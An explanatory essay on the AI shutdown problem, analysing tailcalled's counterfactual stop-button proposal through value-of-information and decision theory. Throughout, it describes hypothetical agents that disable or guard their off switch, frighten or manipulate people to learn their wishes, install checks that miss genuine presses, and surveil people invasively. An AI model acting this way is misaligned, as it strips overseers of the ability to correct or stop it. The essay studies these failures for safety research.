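# Should an AI agent infer from human behaviour whether it ought to shut down?

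## The stop button and the two worlds

The shutdown problem is how to build an artificial agent that people can reliably switch off and that is still useful while it runs. In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve an objective, and saying that it "wants" or "believes" something means that it behaves as if it did. Some agents, such as DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, pose no difficulty because they have no model of anyone turning them off and no way to interfere. The problem arises when an agent knows about its off switch and can act on that knowledge, because it could disable the switch, talk people out of using it, or copy itself to another server.

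Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied an agent with a shutdown button as a small version of the problem of building AI that accepts correction. They looked for a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) under which the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, has no reason to prevent the press, has no reason to cause it, builds further agents only if those obey the button too, and otherwise maximises its ordinary objective. They found no function that met all five requirements. Later results are mixed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward signal can meet five criteria taken from the 2015 paper across a class of environments in which, among other things, the agent can rewrite its own reward. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for altering any goal to meet four of the original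 requirements, with an extension for the one about further agents.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley's shorter statement of the problem has become a leading one. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) requires the agent to shut down when someone presses the button, not to try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) drops the ban on causing a shutdown request, because an agent whose actions are about to end in catastrophe may do well to encourage people to stop it.

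### Why rewards go wrong

Most of the theory describes agents as maximising expected utility. The expected utility of an action is the average of the scores of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability the agent gives it. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that scores 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The expected utility of watching the toss is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

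For many choices of an agent's ordinary objective V, a running agent achieves more of V than a stopped one. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of this point, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell's robot doesn't need to fear death to disable its off switch, because doing so helps it fetch the coffee. The same would be true if its goal were to cure cancer. Thorstad points to a gap in this argument. Showing that staying on helps with one goal doesn't show that it helps with everything the agent cares about. An agent that also cares about respecting people's preferences may lose more by defying them than it gains by continuing to run. The coffee argument applies to agents whose objective leaves out respect for people's preferences or gives it too little weight.

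An obvious repair is to pay the agent for shutting down. Suppose that finishing a task is worth 10 and that people will press the button with probability 0.3 if the agent leaves it alone. At a cost of 1 to the task, the agent can make a press impossible. For the same cost it can raise the chance of a press to 0.9. Thornley calls these options Leave, Prevent and Cause. Their expected utilities depend on how much the designers pay for shutting down after a press:

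| Reward for shutdown | Leave | Prevent | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 13 | 9 | 18.9 |

With no reward the agent prevents the press, and with a reward of 20 it causes one. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Even at some loss, the agent will prefer any given manoeuvre that makes a press less likely if the reward is low enough, and any that makes a press more likely if the reward is high enough. When the reward is high and the agent cannot reach its own button, its best plan may be to do harm on purpose so that somebody presses it.

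Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, accept this and propose building AIs whose only final goal is to shut down, with obstacles that people remove once the AI has done useful work. In one of their examples, an AI asked for cute pictures of animals produces disturbing ones to get itself switched off. They reply that the AI is then off and its designers can try again, perhaps with a slow shutdown that makes misbehaviour less worthwhile. This may be a reasonable fail-safe, but it doesn't solve the shutdown problem as Thornley states it, because the agent still has every reason to get the button pressed.

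A reward equal to what the task offers, as in the middle row of the table, leaves the agent with nothing to gain from meddling, but only until its prospects change. If a stroke of luck makes the task worth 50, a reward of 10 is too low again and Prevent is again the agent's best option. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, had proposed a correction term that readjusts the reward as the agent's prospects change, a method called utility indifference. It removes the simple incentives in the table, but it also leaves the agent choosing as though nobody will ever press the button. This has an odd consequence, which depends on the difference between learning that something is true and making it true.

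### Learning and intervening

Updating on evidence means shifting probability towards the hypotheses that made the evidence more likely. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its operator wants it switched off. An operator who wants this has an 80 per cent chance of walking over to the button within the hour. An operator who doesn't has a 10 per cent chance of walking over for another reason, such as cleaning the panel. The overall probability of a visit is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, of which 0.40 comes from the case in which the operator wants a shutdown. If the agent sees the operator walk over, its probability for that case rises to 0.40 / 0.45, or about 89 per cent. If the hour passes without a visit, it falls to about 18 per cent.

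An intervention, by contrast, sets a variable X to a value x from outside, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(X = x). Whatever X influences will change accordingly, but X's usual causes stay as they were, and an observer who knows about the intervention learns nothing about them from X.

Soares and colleagues' coin example shows why it matters whether the agent conditions on the button staying up or treats it as an intervention. Under utility indifference, the agent values each plan by the V it expects given that the button stays up. If the agent can build a small mechanical arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails, then a button that is still up means the coin landed heads, so the plan with the arm scores 10, while simply watching scores 5. The agent therefore builds the arm, which doesn't affect the coin and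 only makes the agent shut down on bad news. If the agent instead evaluates the plan under do(button = up), the button is assumed to stay up whatever the arm does. The coin is still fair, and the plan scores 5 with or without the arm, so the agent has no reason to prefer building it. Soares and colleagues thought that some kind of counterfactual reasoning like this might fix the problem, but left it to future work.

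### tailcalled's proposal

In *Stop button* (2021), tailcalled, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, proposed a method in which the designer intervenes on what people do, rather than adjusting the agent's values as Armstrong's method does.

The proposal needs a second objective, B, which the agent meets when someone or something presses the button and the agent then shuts down, say within a minute. Let T be 1 if a human tries to press the button and 0 if no human does. Let π be the agent's policy, its whole plan for what to do in response to whatever it may observe. Writing E for expected value, the agent picks the policy that maximises

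U(π) = E[B | do(T = 1), π] + E[V | do(T = 0), π].

The agent's score is the sum of how reliably it would shut down if someone tried to press the button (the B term) and how well it would pursue V if nobody did. Both terms always count, and neither is a forecast of what will happen. An agent that has run undisturbed for years can score high on the B term throughout, because that term depends on what would happen if somebody tried.

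To compute the two terms, the agent needs a causal model of the world with an identifiable part that represents people trying to press the button. The agent sets that part to a chosen value and simulates everything else. This is a demanding requirement. tailcalled suggests using one model for physics and another for persons, joined only through the human body, so that a designer could swap in a person who wants to press the button. The post also uses "wanting to press" and "trying to press" interchangeably, and it doesn't specify whose wish counts. Taken literally, the V term covers only the case in which no human tries to press the button.

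Suppose B and V each run from 0 to 1, and an agent that leaves the button alone scores 0.95 on B (because a person hurrying to the button might trip) and 1 on V, for a total of 1.95. Three familiar temptations then look unattractive.

Blocking the button reduces B to 0, because a person who tries to press it will fail. It adds nothing to V, because V is computed for the case in which nobody tries. The total drops to 1. As tailcalled concedes, the agent still has a faint incentive to guard the button against presses that no human intends, such as accidental ones.

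If the agent presses the button itself, B rises to 1 and V collapses to 0, because the agent is now off even in the case where nobody wanted that. It has paid 1 to gain 0.05. Matters change if people cannot reach the button, since then the agent's own press is the only way to satisfy B. The best arrangement, on this scoring, is one in which people are able to press and are under no pressure to do so. (The missing 0.05 also gives the agent a reason to monitor people closely for any wish to press.)

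The agent also gains nothing by manipulating people. In one term a human tries to press the button whatever the agent has said or done, and in the other no human does, so flattery and threats take effort without changing either term's value. The drawback, as tailcalled points out, is that the threat of the button does not discipline the agent, so it will try to please people only if V gives it a reason to. V may also give it separate reasons to hide things.

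tailcalled checks the idea against a table of fourteen scenarios, each scored on both terms. Four of them show what the scoring rewards:

| What happens | B, if a human tries to press | V, if no human does |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly agent optimises; nobody shuts it down, though they could | High | High |
| A friendly agent does so well that people decide never to stop it and destroy the button | Low | High |
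| An unfriendly agent makes paper clips; people want to stop it, and it turns them into paper clips first | Low | High |
| An unfriendly agent makes paper clips; people press the button and it stops, but its drones carry on and kill everyone | High | High |

The paper-clip agent rightly loses points for killing its operators. The destroyed button is a more awkward case. People freely chose to destroy it, but the agent's score still falls, so the agent has a reason to argue with them. In another scenario, the agent explains why the button matters, people agree to keep it, and the score is high again. The design is meant to make persuasion pointless, but the intervention only fixes whether people try to press the button, so the agent can still gain by persuading them to keep it. The drone scenario is worse, because the agent gets a perfect score even though nobody is left alive. B requires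 only that this particular agent stop, and tailcalled admits that the scheme gives it no incentive to connect its helpers to the button. The post attributes this to the lack of a good measure of the agent's impact on the world, which is a separate and substantial research problem.

### One sum, two worlds

Nothing in the formula so far mentions uncertainty. It enters by a short piece of algebra. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number changes none of the agent's choices, so an agent that maximises U also maximises half of U:

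½ U(π) = ½ E[B | do(T = 1), π] + ½ E[V | do(T = 0), π].

The right-hand side is the expected utility of an agent that believes a fair coin has put it in one of two worlds. In the stop world, people want it shut down, and B is the objective that counts. In the continue world, they do not, and V counts. The agent's live objective is the one that counts in the world it is actually in. The agent cannot see how the coin landed, so it has to choose one policy without knowing which objective is live.

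In tailcalled's description too, the agent acts as if it had a fixed 50 per cent uncertainty about whether it should stop or continue. The 50 per cent comes from the equal weights in the sum, not from an estimate of how often people want to turn machines off. If a designer wrote 3B + V instead, the agent would act as if the stop world were three times as likely as the other. It would act the same way if it treated the two worlds as equally likely but the stop world as three times as important, so nobody could distinguish the two descriptions by observing its behaviour.

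A single policy can still act differently in the two worlds if it responds to a difference between them. By construction, the only root difference is whether people try to press the button, and all other differences follow from that. The operator's walk across the room, which moved the agent in the earlier example from 50 to 89 per cent, is therefore the kind of evidence available to such an agent. tailcalled describes this as a kind of respect for people's "free will", because the agent treats what they freely choose to do about the button as a clue to which objective it should pursue.

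In the post's training method, the designers run the agent through simulated scenarios, swapping in a person who wants to press the button in some and a person who never will in others. They reward the agent for B in the first kind and for V in the second, without telling it which kind it is in. A follow-up by the same writer, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* (2021), describes the aim as rewarding a causal connection between what people want and what happens. It applies the scheme to an AI that orders food for a meetup. Each training episode has a secret target dish, the simulated guests talk about wanting it, and the AI is rewarded if they end up eating it. The guests' conversation is its only clue to the dish, so it learns to rely on what they say. The stop button scheme works the same way, with B and V as the only two targets.

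It matters that the agent chooses a whole policy in advance. In the comments under *Stop button*, tailcalled considers an agent that instead applies the sum to each action separately. That agent would never conclude that it was in one world or the other. It would keep preparing for both, whatever people did, because both terms stay in the sum.

Which objectives the agent is uncertain between also matters. Soares and colleagues had warned that doubt about the objective does not make an agent willing to stop. Their example is an agent built to maximise people's inner satisfaction but unsure what produces it. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. In tailcalled's scheme, shutting down is one of the two candidate objectives, so the evidence can favour stopping.

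The construction depends on an independence assumption, that nothing the agent does affects whether people want it shut down. Under this assumption, people's behaviour reliably indicates which objective applies. Everyone involved knows the assumption is false of real people. Outside the simulation, people object to an agent because of what it has done, and Nate Soares, the lead author of the 2015 paper, argued in the comments that an agent eager to learn which world it is in might frighten people just to see how they react. The agent with the most reason to read human behaviour for evidence of whether it ought to shut down may therefore also have reason to manufacture that evidence.

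## Why it pays the agent to know which world it is in

How much reason an agent has to read people's behaviour depends on what it would do differently if it knew which world it was in. In the comments under *Stop button*, tailcalled went through questions that the agent might consider and gave a plain yes to the one about observing people. Soares spoke of a "strong instrumental incentive" to find out. Neither said how large the incentive is, but it can be measured using what decision theory calls the value of information, which is how much better the agent expects to do if it learns something before it chooses.

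### A worked example

Suppose that shutting down is worth 1 in the stop world and optimising V is worth v in the continue world. The wrong choice is worth 0 in either world, and the agent starts out treating the two worlds as equally likely. If p is its current probability for the stop world, shutting down has an expected utility of p, and optimising has an expected utility of (1 − p)v. Shutting down is at least as good when p ≥ (1 − p)v, which rearranges to

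p ≥ v / (1 + v).

The right-hand side is the agent's cutoff, which is 1/2 when v is 1, 2/3 when v is 2 and 0.9 when v is 9. The more the agent loses by stopping wrongly, the surer it has to be before it stops. Designers set this cutoff, knowingly or not, when they scale the two objectives. If B and V both run from 0 to 1 and a designer writes 3B + V, then v is in effect 1/3, and the agent shuts down once the probability of the stop world reaches 25 per cent.

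If v = 2, an agent with no evidence optimises, because that yields 0.5 × 2 = 1 on average and shutting down yields only 0.5. If it could learn for certain which world it was in, it would get 1 half the time and 2 the other half, an average of 1.5. Perfect information is therefore worth 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 to it.

Actual signs are fallible. Let a sign point to the right world 80 per cent of the time, whichever world that is. When it points to the stop world, the agent's probability for that world rises to 0.8, which is above the cutoff of 2/3, so the agent shuts down and expects 0.8. When it points to the continue world, the probability falls to 0.2, and the agent optimises and expects 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The two results are equally likely, so an agent that looks before choosing expects 1.2, and the sign is worth 0.2. (The operator's walk to the button, in the earlier example, is a slightly better sign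 and is worth 0.3.)

### Good's theorem

In this example, the agent never expects to do worse by looking, and this holds generally. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises it, and raises it only if some result would change the agent's choice. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) describes the proof as a response to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anybody should prefer a probability based on more evidence when one based on less is just as correct relative to its own evidence. Good answered that the better-informed probability leads to better choices. Frank Ramsey had sketched a similar proof in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

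The proof takes a few lines. For each act a and each possible result e of the observation, let g(a, e) be the part of a's expected utility that comes from the cases in which e occurs. To find it, multiply the utility of a in each world by the probability that the agent is in that world and gets result e, then add up over the worlds. An agent that chooses without looking must take one act for all results, so the most it can expect is maxₐ Σₑ g(a, e). An agent that looks first can take the best act for each result, which gives Σₑ maxₐ g(a, e). On every result, the best act for that result does at least as well as any other act, so

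Σₑ maxₐ g(a, e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ g(a, e).

The two sides are equal only if one act is best, or tied for best, on every result. With v = 2 and the 80 per cent sign, the values of g are:

| | Sign points to stop | Sign points to continue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Optimise | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Better act for each result | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the proof to a choice of tax policy. A US government that wants the highest total income can impose one tax regime on the whole country or give each State the regime that suits it best. The State-by-State policy does at least as well in every State, so it does at least as well overall.

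All of this holds only on average, and a particular look can still turn out badly. The sign in the example is wrong one time in five, so an agent that follows it will sometimes shut down when people wanted it to carry on.

Good's theorem concerns uncertainty about facts, but this agent is uncertain about which objective counts, so the theorem may not apply directly. The two-worlds construction addresses this by treating which objective counts as a fact about the world. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) cites a precedent from the 1970s, when Cyert and DeGroot modelled doubt about one's own values as doubt about an unknown quantity, which a person can estimate by updating on evidence in the usual way.

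### When a sign is not good enough

Now let v = 9. Without a sign, the agent optimises and expects 4.5. An 80 per cent sign that points to the stop world raises that world's probability to 0.8, but the cutoff is now 0.9, so the agent still optimises, as it does if the sign points the other way. Since neither result changes what it does, it still expects 4.5 and the sign is worth nothing. Even after seeing the operator walk to the button, which raised the probability to 0.89, the agent would keep optimising.

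Such an agent still benefits from learning what people want. Perfect information would bring it 5 on average, a gain of 0.5, the same as when v was 2. The gain is 0.5 for every v of 1 or more, because knowing the truth gains the agent 1 in the stop world, where it would otherwise have gone on optimising, and it gives that world a probability of one half. Raising v makes weak evidence useless but does not change the value of conclusive evidence.

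Weak signs can also add up. Suppose the agent has two signs that are each right 80 per cent of the time and err independently. If both point to the stop world, the probability of that world rises to 16/17, or about 94 per cent, and the agent shuts down. This happens 34 per cent of the time, and each time shutting down beats optimising by 16/17 − 9/17 = 7/17. The pair is therefore worth 0.34 × 7/17 = 0.14, although either sign alone is worth nothing. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) proves that information has no value if every result leaves the agent's beliefs in the range where its present choice is still best, and positive value if some result might take them outside it. For an agent with v = 9, optimising remains best while the probability of the stop world is between 0 and 0.9. A frown or an irritable email will not raise that probability above 0.9, so the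 agent has a reason to look for evidence that will.

A commenter under *Stop button* pointed out that an apparent button press may be a fabricated camera image. If V is large compared with B, stopping by mistake loses the agent a lot, so it has an incentive to disable any mechanism that would shut it down before it has had time to be really sure. tailcalled agreed that designers would have to consider how bad each kind of error is when setting the sizes of the objectives. An agent with v = 9, for example, treats one mistaken shutdown as being as bad as nine failures to shut down, and few people who wanted a stop button would choose that ratio on purpose.

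### No curiosity required

The agent does not have to be curious for any of this to hold. Neither B nor V gives it credit for knowing things. Information is instrumentally valuable to it, meaning valuable only as a means to something else, and the whole of that value comes from having two objectives that call for different actions and not knowing which one is live. (An agent with V alone might also watch people closely, but in order to see a shutdown coming and prevent it.)

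The agent does not need to know which world it is in. Ahmed and Salow argue that an agent benefits from making its act depend on the answer to a question, whether or not it ever learns the answer. In their example, someone programs a computer to place a bet one way or the other depending on what a coin is made of, and never finds out what it is made of. Similarly, a stop button that cuts the power turns the agent off in the stop world and leaves it on in the continue world, whether or not the agent knows which one it is in. In the earlier scoring of tailcalled's proposal, an agent that left a working button alone got 0.95 on B, so perfect knowledge of people's wishes could add no more than 0.05 to that term. Inferring people's wishes helps the agent far more when the button is unreliable or nobody can reach it.

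### Waiting and keeping options open

Evidence is only useful if the agent can still act on it when it arrives. An agent that may learn more therefore has a reason to put off steps it cannot reverse.

Suppose again that v = 2, and that the agent could raise v to 2.2 by scrapping the equipment it needs for shutting down and using the parts. If it expects no further evidence, it should do so, because scrapping the equipment yields 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.1 and keeping it yields 1. If the 80 per cent sign is due tomorrow, it should keep the equipment, because that yields 1.2 and scrapping it still yields 1.1. But the agent has this reason to keep the equipment only while it expects to learn more. Once the sign has pointed to the continue world and the agent expects no others, scrapping the equipment yields 1.76 and keeping it yields 1.6. Another commenter under *Stop button* predicted this, saying the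 agent would destroy the button once it was confident that people did not want to use it. tailcalled accepted that this would happen if the simulated training runs were long enough.

In arguing with tailcalled, Soares said that an agent does better if it finds out early which objective is live than if it uses resources to cover both until late. Waiting for evidence can also reduce what the agent achieves. Suppose it has to stand idle until the 80 per cent sign arrives, and loses a fraction c of V by starting late. With v = 2, it expects 0.4 + 0.8(1 − c), which is better than acting at once as long as c is below a quarter. For perfect information it would give up as much as half of V, but with v = 9 it would give up only a ninth. An agent with a large V therefore needs strong evidence but will give up only a small fraction of V to wait for it, so evidence it can get quickly is especially attractive.

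Shutting down is usually harder to reverse than continuing to run, because a stopped agent cannot restart itself. An agent that expects better evidence therefore has a reason to keep running and decide later. Soares described a case in which people's behaviour reveals the live objective only after some unknown date, which has an even chance of falling within the first year. In the first few days the agent resists shutdown, because people's wish to stop it probably carries no information yet. After twenty years it treats their wishes as good evidence. tailcalled replied by redefining the stop world to include every history in which a human ever tries to press the button. The researcher Jessica Taylor noted a similar delay in a model based on a die roll.

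Good's theorem compares choosing now with choosing after an observation, so it does not support collecting free evidence for ever and never choosing. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, considers a decision-maker who always has more free information available and can always postpone the decision a little longer. If this person never turned evidence down, they would never act. A deadline removes this problem, and B has one. As tailcalled defines it, B requires the agent to shut down within about a minute of the press, so an agent that spends an hour making sure has already failed.

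### Where the theorem fails

Good's proof has conditions. The observation must be free and must leave the agent with the same acts to choose from. The agent must maximise expected utility, and it must be certain that it will update correctly and then pick the best act. The states of the world must not depend on what it does. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that AI agents may well violate some of these conditions, and that an agent which does can be rational in refusing to learn what people want. (Neth has a separate objection about people who send misleading signals, but it concerns obeying people's answers, not learning them.)

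One group of exceptions comes from how an agent treats risk. Under the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, an agent can give bad outcomes more weight than their probability justifies. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) sets out the calculation. It starts from the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a number smaller than the probability x of getting at least that improvement, such as x². With that weighting and v = 9, optimising blind scores 0.5² × 9 = 2.25. If the agent sees the 80 per cent sign, it will follow it, which gives it an 80 per cent chance of getting at least 1 and a 40 per cent chance of getting 9. That scores 0.8² × 1 + 0.4² × 8 = 1.92, so by its own standard the agent does better not to look. With v = 2 the same agent would look, since looking scores 0.8 and acting blind scores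 0.5. Giving extra weight to the worst case can therefore give an agent that values V highly a reason to avoid finding out what people want, even though it sounds like a safety feature and Neth thinks designers might reasonably want it.

Other agents have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem does not hold for them under plausible decision rules. Suppose v = 2, and the agent is sure that the two worlds are equally likely but has no idea how reliable the sign is. It chooses the option with the highest worst-case expected value. Before looking at the sign, it can optimise, with an expected value of 1. After looking, the probability of the stop world could be anything from 0 to 1, depending on how reliable the sign is. The agent then randomises, shutting down with probability 2/3, which has an expected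 value of 2/3 in either world. Looking therefore lowers the value it can expect by 1/3. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) shows that the best plan for such an agent, made in advance, can be to ignore the observation. An agent that could keep to that plan would lose nothing by looking here, so the loss comes from making a new decision after looking.

In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth proves under fairly mild assumptions that even the slightest doubt about meeting the condition on updating makes free evidence harmful in some choice, although that condition looks the easiest to meet. In Neth's example, Ann can watch one toss of a fair coin before deciding whether to bet on the next. The first toss doesn't help her predict the second, but there is a chance ε that after watching it she will fall for the gambler's fallacy and take a bet that loses 50 cents on average.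 Watching is therefore worth −ε/2 dollars to her. The agent with v = 9 can be in the same position. It ought to ignore a sign that is right 80 per cent of the time, but suppose there is a chance ε that it will shut down when the sign points to the stop world. It would then get 0.8 on average instead of the 1.8 it would get by optimising. The sign points to the stop world half the time, so looking is again worth −ε/2.

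An AI agent has reason to doubt that it will update correctly, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general and any physical machine can malfunction. But the resulting aversion to evidence need not be strong. With v = 2, the agent should shut down on the 80 per cent sign anyway, so overreacting to it does no harm. In another of Neth's examples, where the first toss is informative, Ann should refuse to watch only if she puts the chance of overreacting above one in seven. Such doubts matter most when the evidence is weak, and the remedy is again better evidence.

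Ahmed and Salow give a stranger case, about blurred perception. A clock has one hand, sixty possible positions and no markings, and an observer can place the hand only to within one position either way. If it points to 53, the observer can tell only that it points to 52, 53 or 54, two of which are even. A glance therefore always favours the wrong answer to whether the number is odd or even, so someone about to bet on that question should not look. Good's proof excludes this case by assuming that the possible results of an observation never overlap. The example relies on the disputed view that people can receive evidence without being able to tell exactly what it is.

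The last condition is that states do not depend on acts. Skyrms shows that the theorem can fail without it, using a version of Newcomb's problem. A good predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected the player to take that box alone. The player may also take a second box that visibly holds a thousand dollars. Suppose the player is first offered a look inside the closed box. A player who judges acts by what they are evidence for will decline, because after looking they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty. Skyrms holds that the theorem survives if the player judges acts only by what they cause. According to later work that Neth cites, it can fail on that view too when acts and states are correlated.

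The shutdown agent needs to learn what people want. In his proposal, tailcalled assumes that the agent's acts don't affect this, but people who notice that a machine is studying them may change their minds about whether to keep it running. Skyrms uses a scene from an Abbott and Costello film to illustrate how checking a state can change it. Costello has to keep a match dry until they need it, but he lights it beforehand to make sure it is dry, so it can't be used again.

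## Watching people for signs that they want a shutdown

An agent can observe button presses, gestures, complaints and long periods of inaction, but it cannot observe what people want. Any of these behaviours is evidence that people want a shutdown only if it is more likely when they want one than when they do not. The ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the evidence. In the earlier example, the operator walks to the button with probability 0.8 if they want a shutdown and 0.1 if they do not, so the ratio is 8.

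To update, the agent multiplies its odds for the stop world (the probability of that world divided by the probability of the other) by the ratio. An agent that starts at even odds should therefore shut down on any sign with a ratio of at least v, which is the cutoff v/(1 + v) written as odds. The figures below are invented, for a single hour of running, but the order is what one would expect:

| What happens within the hour | Probability in the stop world | Probability in the continue world | Ratio | Stop world's probability afterwards |
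|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone presses the button | 70% | 0.7% | 100 | 99% |
| A hand reaches towards the button | 75% | 3% | 25 | 96% |
| Someone complains about the agent | 45% | 30% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Silence | 17% | 68% | 1/4 | 20% |

With these figures, v must be between 1/4 and 25 for the agent to keep working through an hour when nobody moves but stop when it sees a reaching hand. If v is below 1/4, the agent shuts down even when nobody has moved.

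No simulated person in tailcalled's continue world ever tries to press the button, so every press or reaching hand there is an accident or a misreading. An attempt that the agent recognised for certain would therefore settle the question. A complaint is weaker evidence because people grumble about machines they don't want to stop. Silence is evidence only if people could have broken it. If nobody can reach the button, or nobody knows it exists, silence is equally likely in both worlds and has a likelihood ratio of 1. When a reach ends in a press, the agent cannot multiply 25 by 100, because most deliberate presses begin with a reach and the two signs are not independent.

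How well the agent recognises an attempt to shut it down depends on the behaviour it saw in training. In *Stop button*, tailcalled asks for realistic simulated attempts that cover the range of what people would do. Otherwise, a person might have to act in some peculiar way before the agent let them press the button. Charlie Steiner, a commenter, counted this among the unsolved complications, since an agent that generalises badly from its training may shut down too rarely or too often.

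### Wishes, accidents and force

Someone can press the shutdown button without wanting a shutdown. Because tailcalled's agent models physics and people separately, it can conclude that someone fell on the button or was forced to press it. It cannot conclude that a person's wish to press it is mistaken, because the scheme defines the stop world as the one in which people want a shutdown and has no other standard for judging that wish. As tailcalled points out, a designer could add noise to the simulated wishes so that the agent allows for mistaken ones. That agent would have grounds to overrule people, and a commenter worried that it might also distort what they know in order to prevent whichever mistake it gave more weight to.

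The same commenter said that the proposal makes progress only if "the human wants to press the button" is easier for an AI to know than other facts about what people want, and found this plausible but unclear. tailcalled relied on a similar assumption, and elsewhere in the thread doubted that anyone can infer human values from behaviour, preferring to work with simple, concrete acts, which are more predictable.

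Several of the post's scenarios test the difference between someone pressing the button and people wanting it pressed. In one, aliens try to turn humanity into "babyeaters", and the agent resists because that outcome would score low on V. If the aliens press the button, the agent stops and humanity loses, so V scores low. If the agent destroys the button to prevent this, B scores low. Both terms score high if the agent guards the button against the aliens, keeps track of what humans want, and stands ready to press it on humans' behalf. The aliens then hack people's brains to make them want the button pressed, and the agent presses it. Both terms still score high, because B depends only on whether people want the button pressed and V covers only the case in which nobody does.

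Under this scheme, the agent therefore ignores a forced button press but shuts down if someone has been forced to want it to. Ordinary duress falls somewhere between these cases. An operator with a gun to their head is trying to press the button but does not, in the usual sense, want the agent off. The proposal uses "trying" and "wanting" interchangeably, so it doesn't specify what the agent should do.

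### Pressing the button for people

The agent has a reason to monitor people because there is a small chance that a person will fail to reach the button, and tailcalled expects the agent to press the button for them as soon as it is sure they want that.

The agent needs stronger evidence before pressing the button itself when people can easily reach it. Suppose, as before, that someone who tries to press succeeds 95 per cent of the time. In the stop world, the agent gains by pressing first only in the 5 per cent of cases where the person would have failed, and in the continue world it loses v. If p is its probability for the stop world, pressing is better when 0.05p > (1 − p)v, so its odds must exceed 20v. With v = 1 and even starting odds, seeing someone reach for the button is enough evidence, but hearing a complaint falls far short. If nobody can reach the button, the gain in the stop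 world is 1 instead of 0.05 and the odds need only exceed v, so the same agent would press after a single complaint.

tailcalled did not find the monitoring "a terrible problem", though it would be neater if the agent were less obsessed with the button. Later, in the comments, tailcalled wrote that the best signals are those closest to the people concerned, and that collecting them could get "kind of invasive". Another of tailcalled's replies to Soares offers some reassurance. A person who wants to press and is able to will simply press, so the information arrives without the agent having to do anything special.

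This reply shows that the agent gains little from watching people, but the agent may still watch them a lot, because neither objective penalises intrusion. An agent that maximises the sum would put a camera in every room for a gain of 0.001 in B, provided the cameras reduced V by less than that. tailcalled hopes that deep learning produces systems that satisfice, meaning that they settle for a good enough result, unless someone pushes them to maximise. That is a guess about training, and the formula sets no limit on how much the agent watches. Designers could make V penalise intrusion, but they would have to think of doing so and choose the right size of penalty.

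How many people the agent must watch also depends on whose wish counts. Read strictly, the condition that "no human" wants a shutdown requires all of humanity to agree to let the agent run, which tailcalled calls obviously unrealistic. The post's alternatives are to count a single person or whoever is nearby, though there may be nobody nearby. Watching more people also produces more false alarms. If each of 1,000 people has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of giving a false sign, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. One operator who has agreed to be watched could probably tolerate tailcalled's agent. Intruding on a whole population is hard to defend, and the evidence gets less reliable as the number of people grows.

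The agent also has a reason to keep people alive, because dead people cannot show whether they would have wanted to press the button. It would avoid killing people and try to stop others from killing them. tailcalled calls this good and useful, but adds that in the worst case the agent might keep people alive in a state worse than death. B requires only that people can form a wish about the button and act on it, and how they fare otherwise depends on V.

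### Shutting down or defending the button

Watching people can convince the agent to carry on as well as to stop. Soares tried to work out what tailcalled's agent would believe, and concluded that it "just checks the humans" and then either shuts down or starts defending the button. Once the agent is confident that it is in the continue world, it regards the button as a hazard, because a press there would end the pursuit of V and achieve nothing the agent values.

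The agent may start defending the button before it has made up its mind, as the commenter who worried about fabricated camera images foresaw. It could do this discreetly by putting a checking step between the button and the power supply. Suppose that accidental presses would stop the agent in 2 per cent of continue-world cases. The check catches all of them, but in the stop world it makes the agent miss a genuine press with probability d. The agent gains from installing the check whenever 0.02v > d. It would therefore accept missing up to 2 per cent of genuine presses if v = 1, and up to 18 per cent if v = 9.

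tailcalled had left this trade-off to the designers, but takes a side in *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*: the agent should shut down at the first indication that somebody wants it to, even if that person then has second thoughts. This accepts more false alarms in return for fewer missed signs, which tailcalled considers probably fine for a stop button under some conditions. It would not suit an AI that has to keep responding to people, such as the one that orders food for a meetup. Guests who change their minds about the pizza expect the order to change too.

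The same commenter asked why the agent wouldn't disable the button, watch whether people reached for it, and then, having learned that B applied, pursue B by some extravagant means without stopping. tailcalled replied that B includes the shutdown, so the agent can't achieve B while it is still running. This rules out the extravagant means, but the agent could still disable the button. If it saw someone reach for the disabled button, it could reconnect it, press it and shut down within a minute. Under tailcalled's scoring, the agent loses nothing by doing this if it recognises attempts as reliably as the button would have worked, and it gains protection from accidents. The alien scenario in which the agent guards the button has the same structure and gets the maximum score. People would then no longer control the switch themselves and would depend on the agent to decide whether they meant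 to use it.

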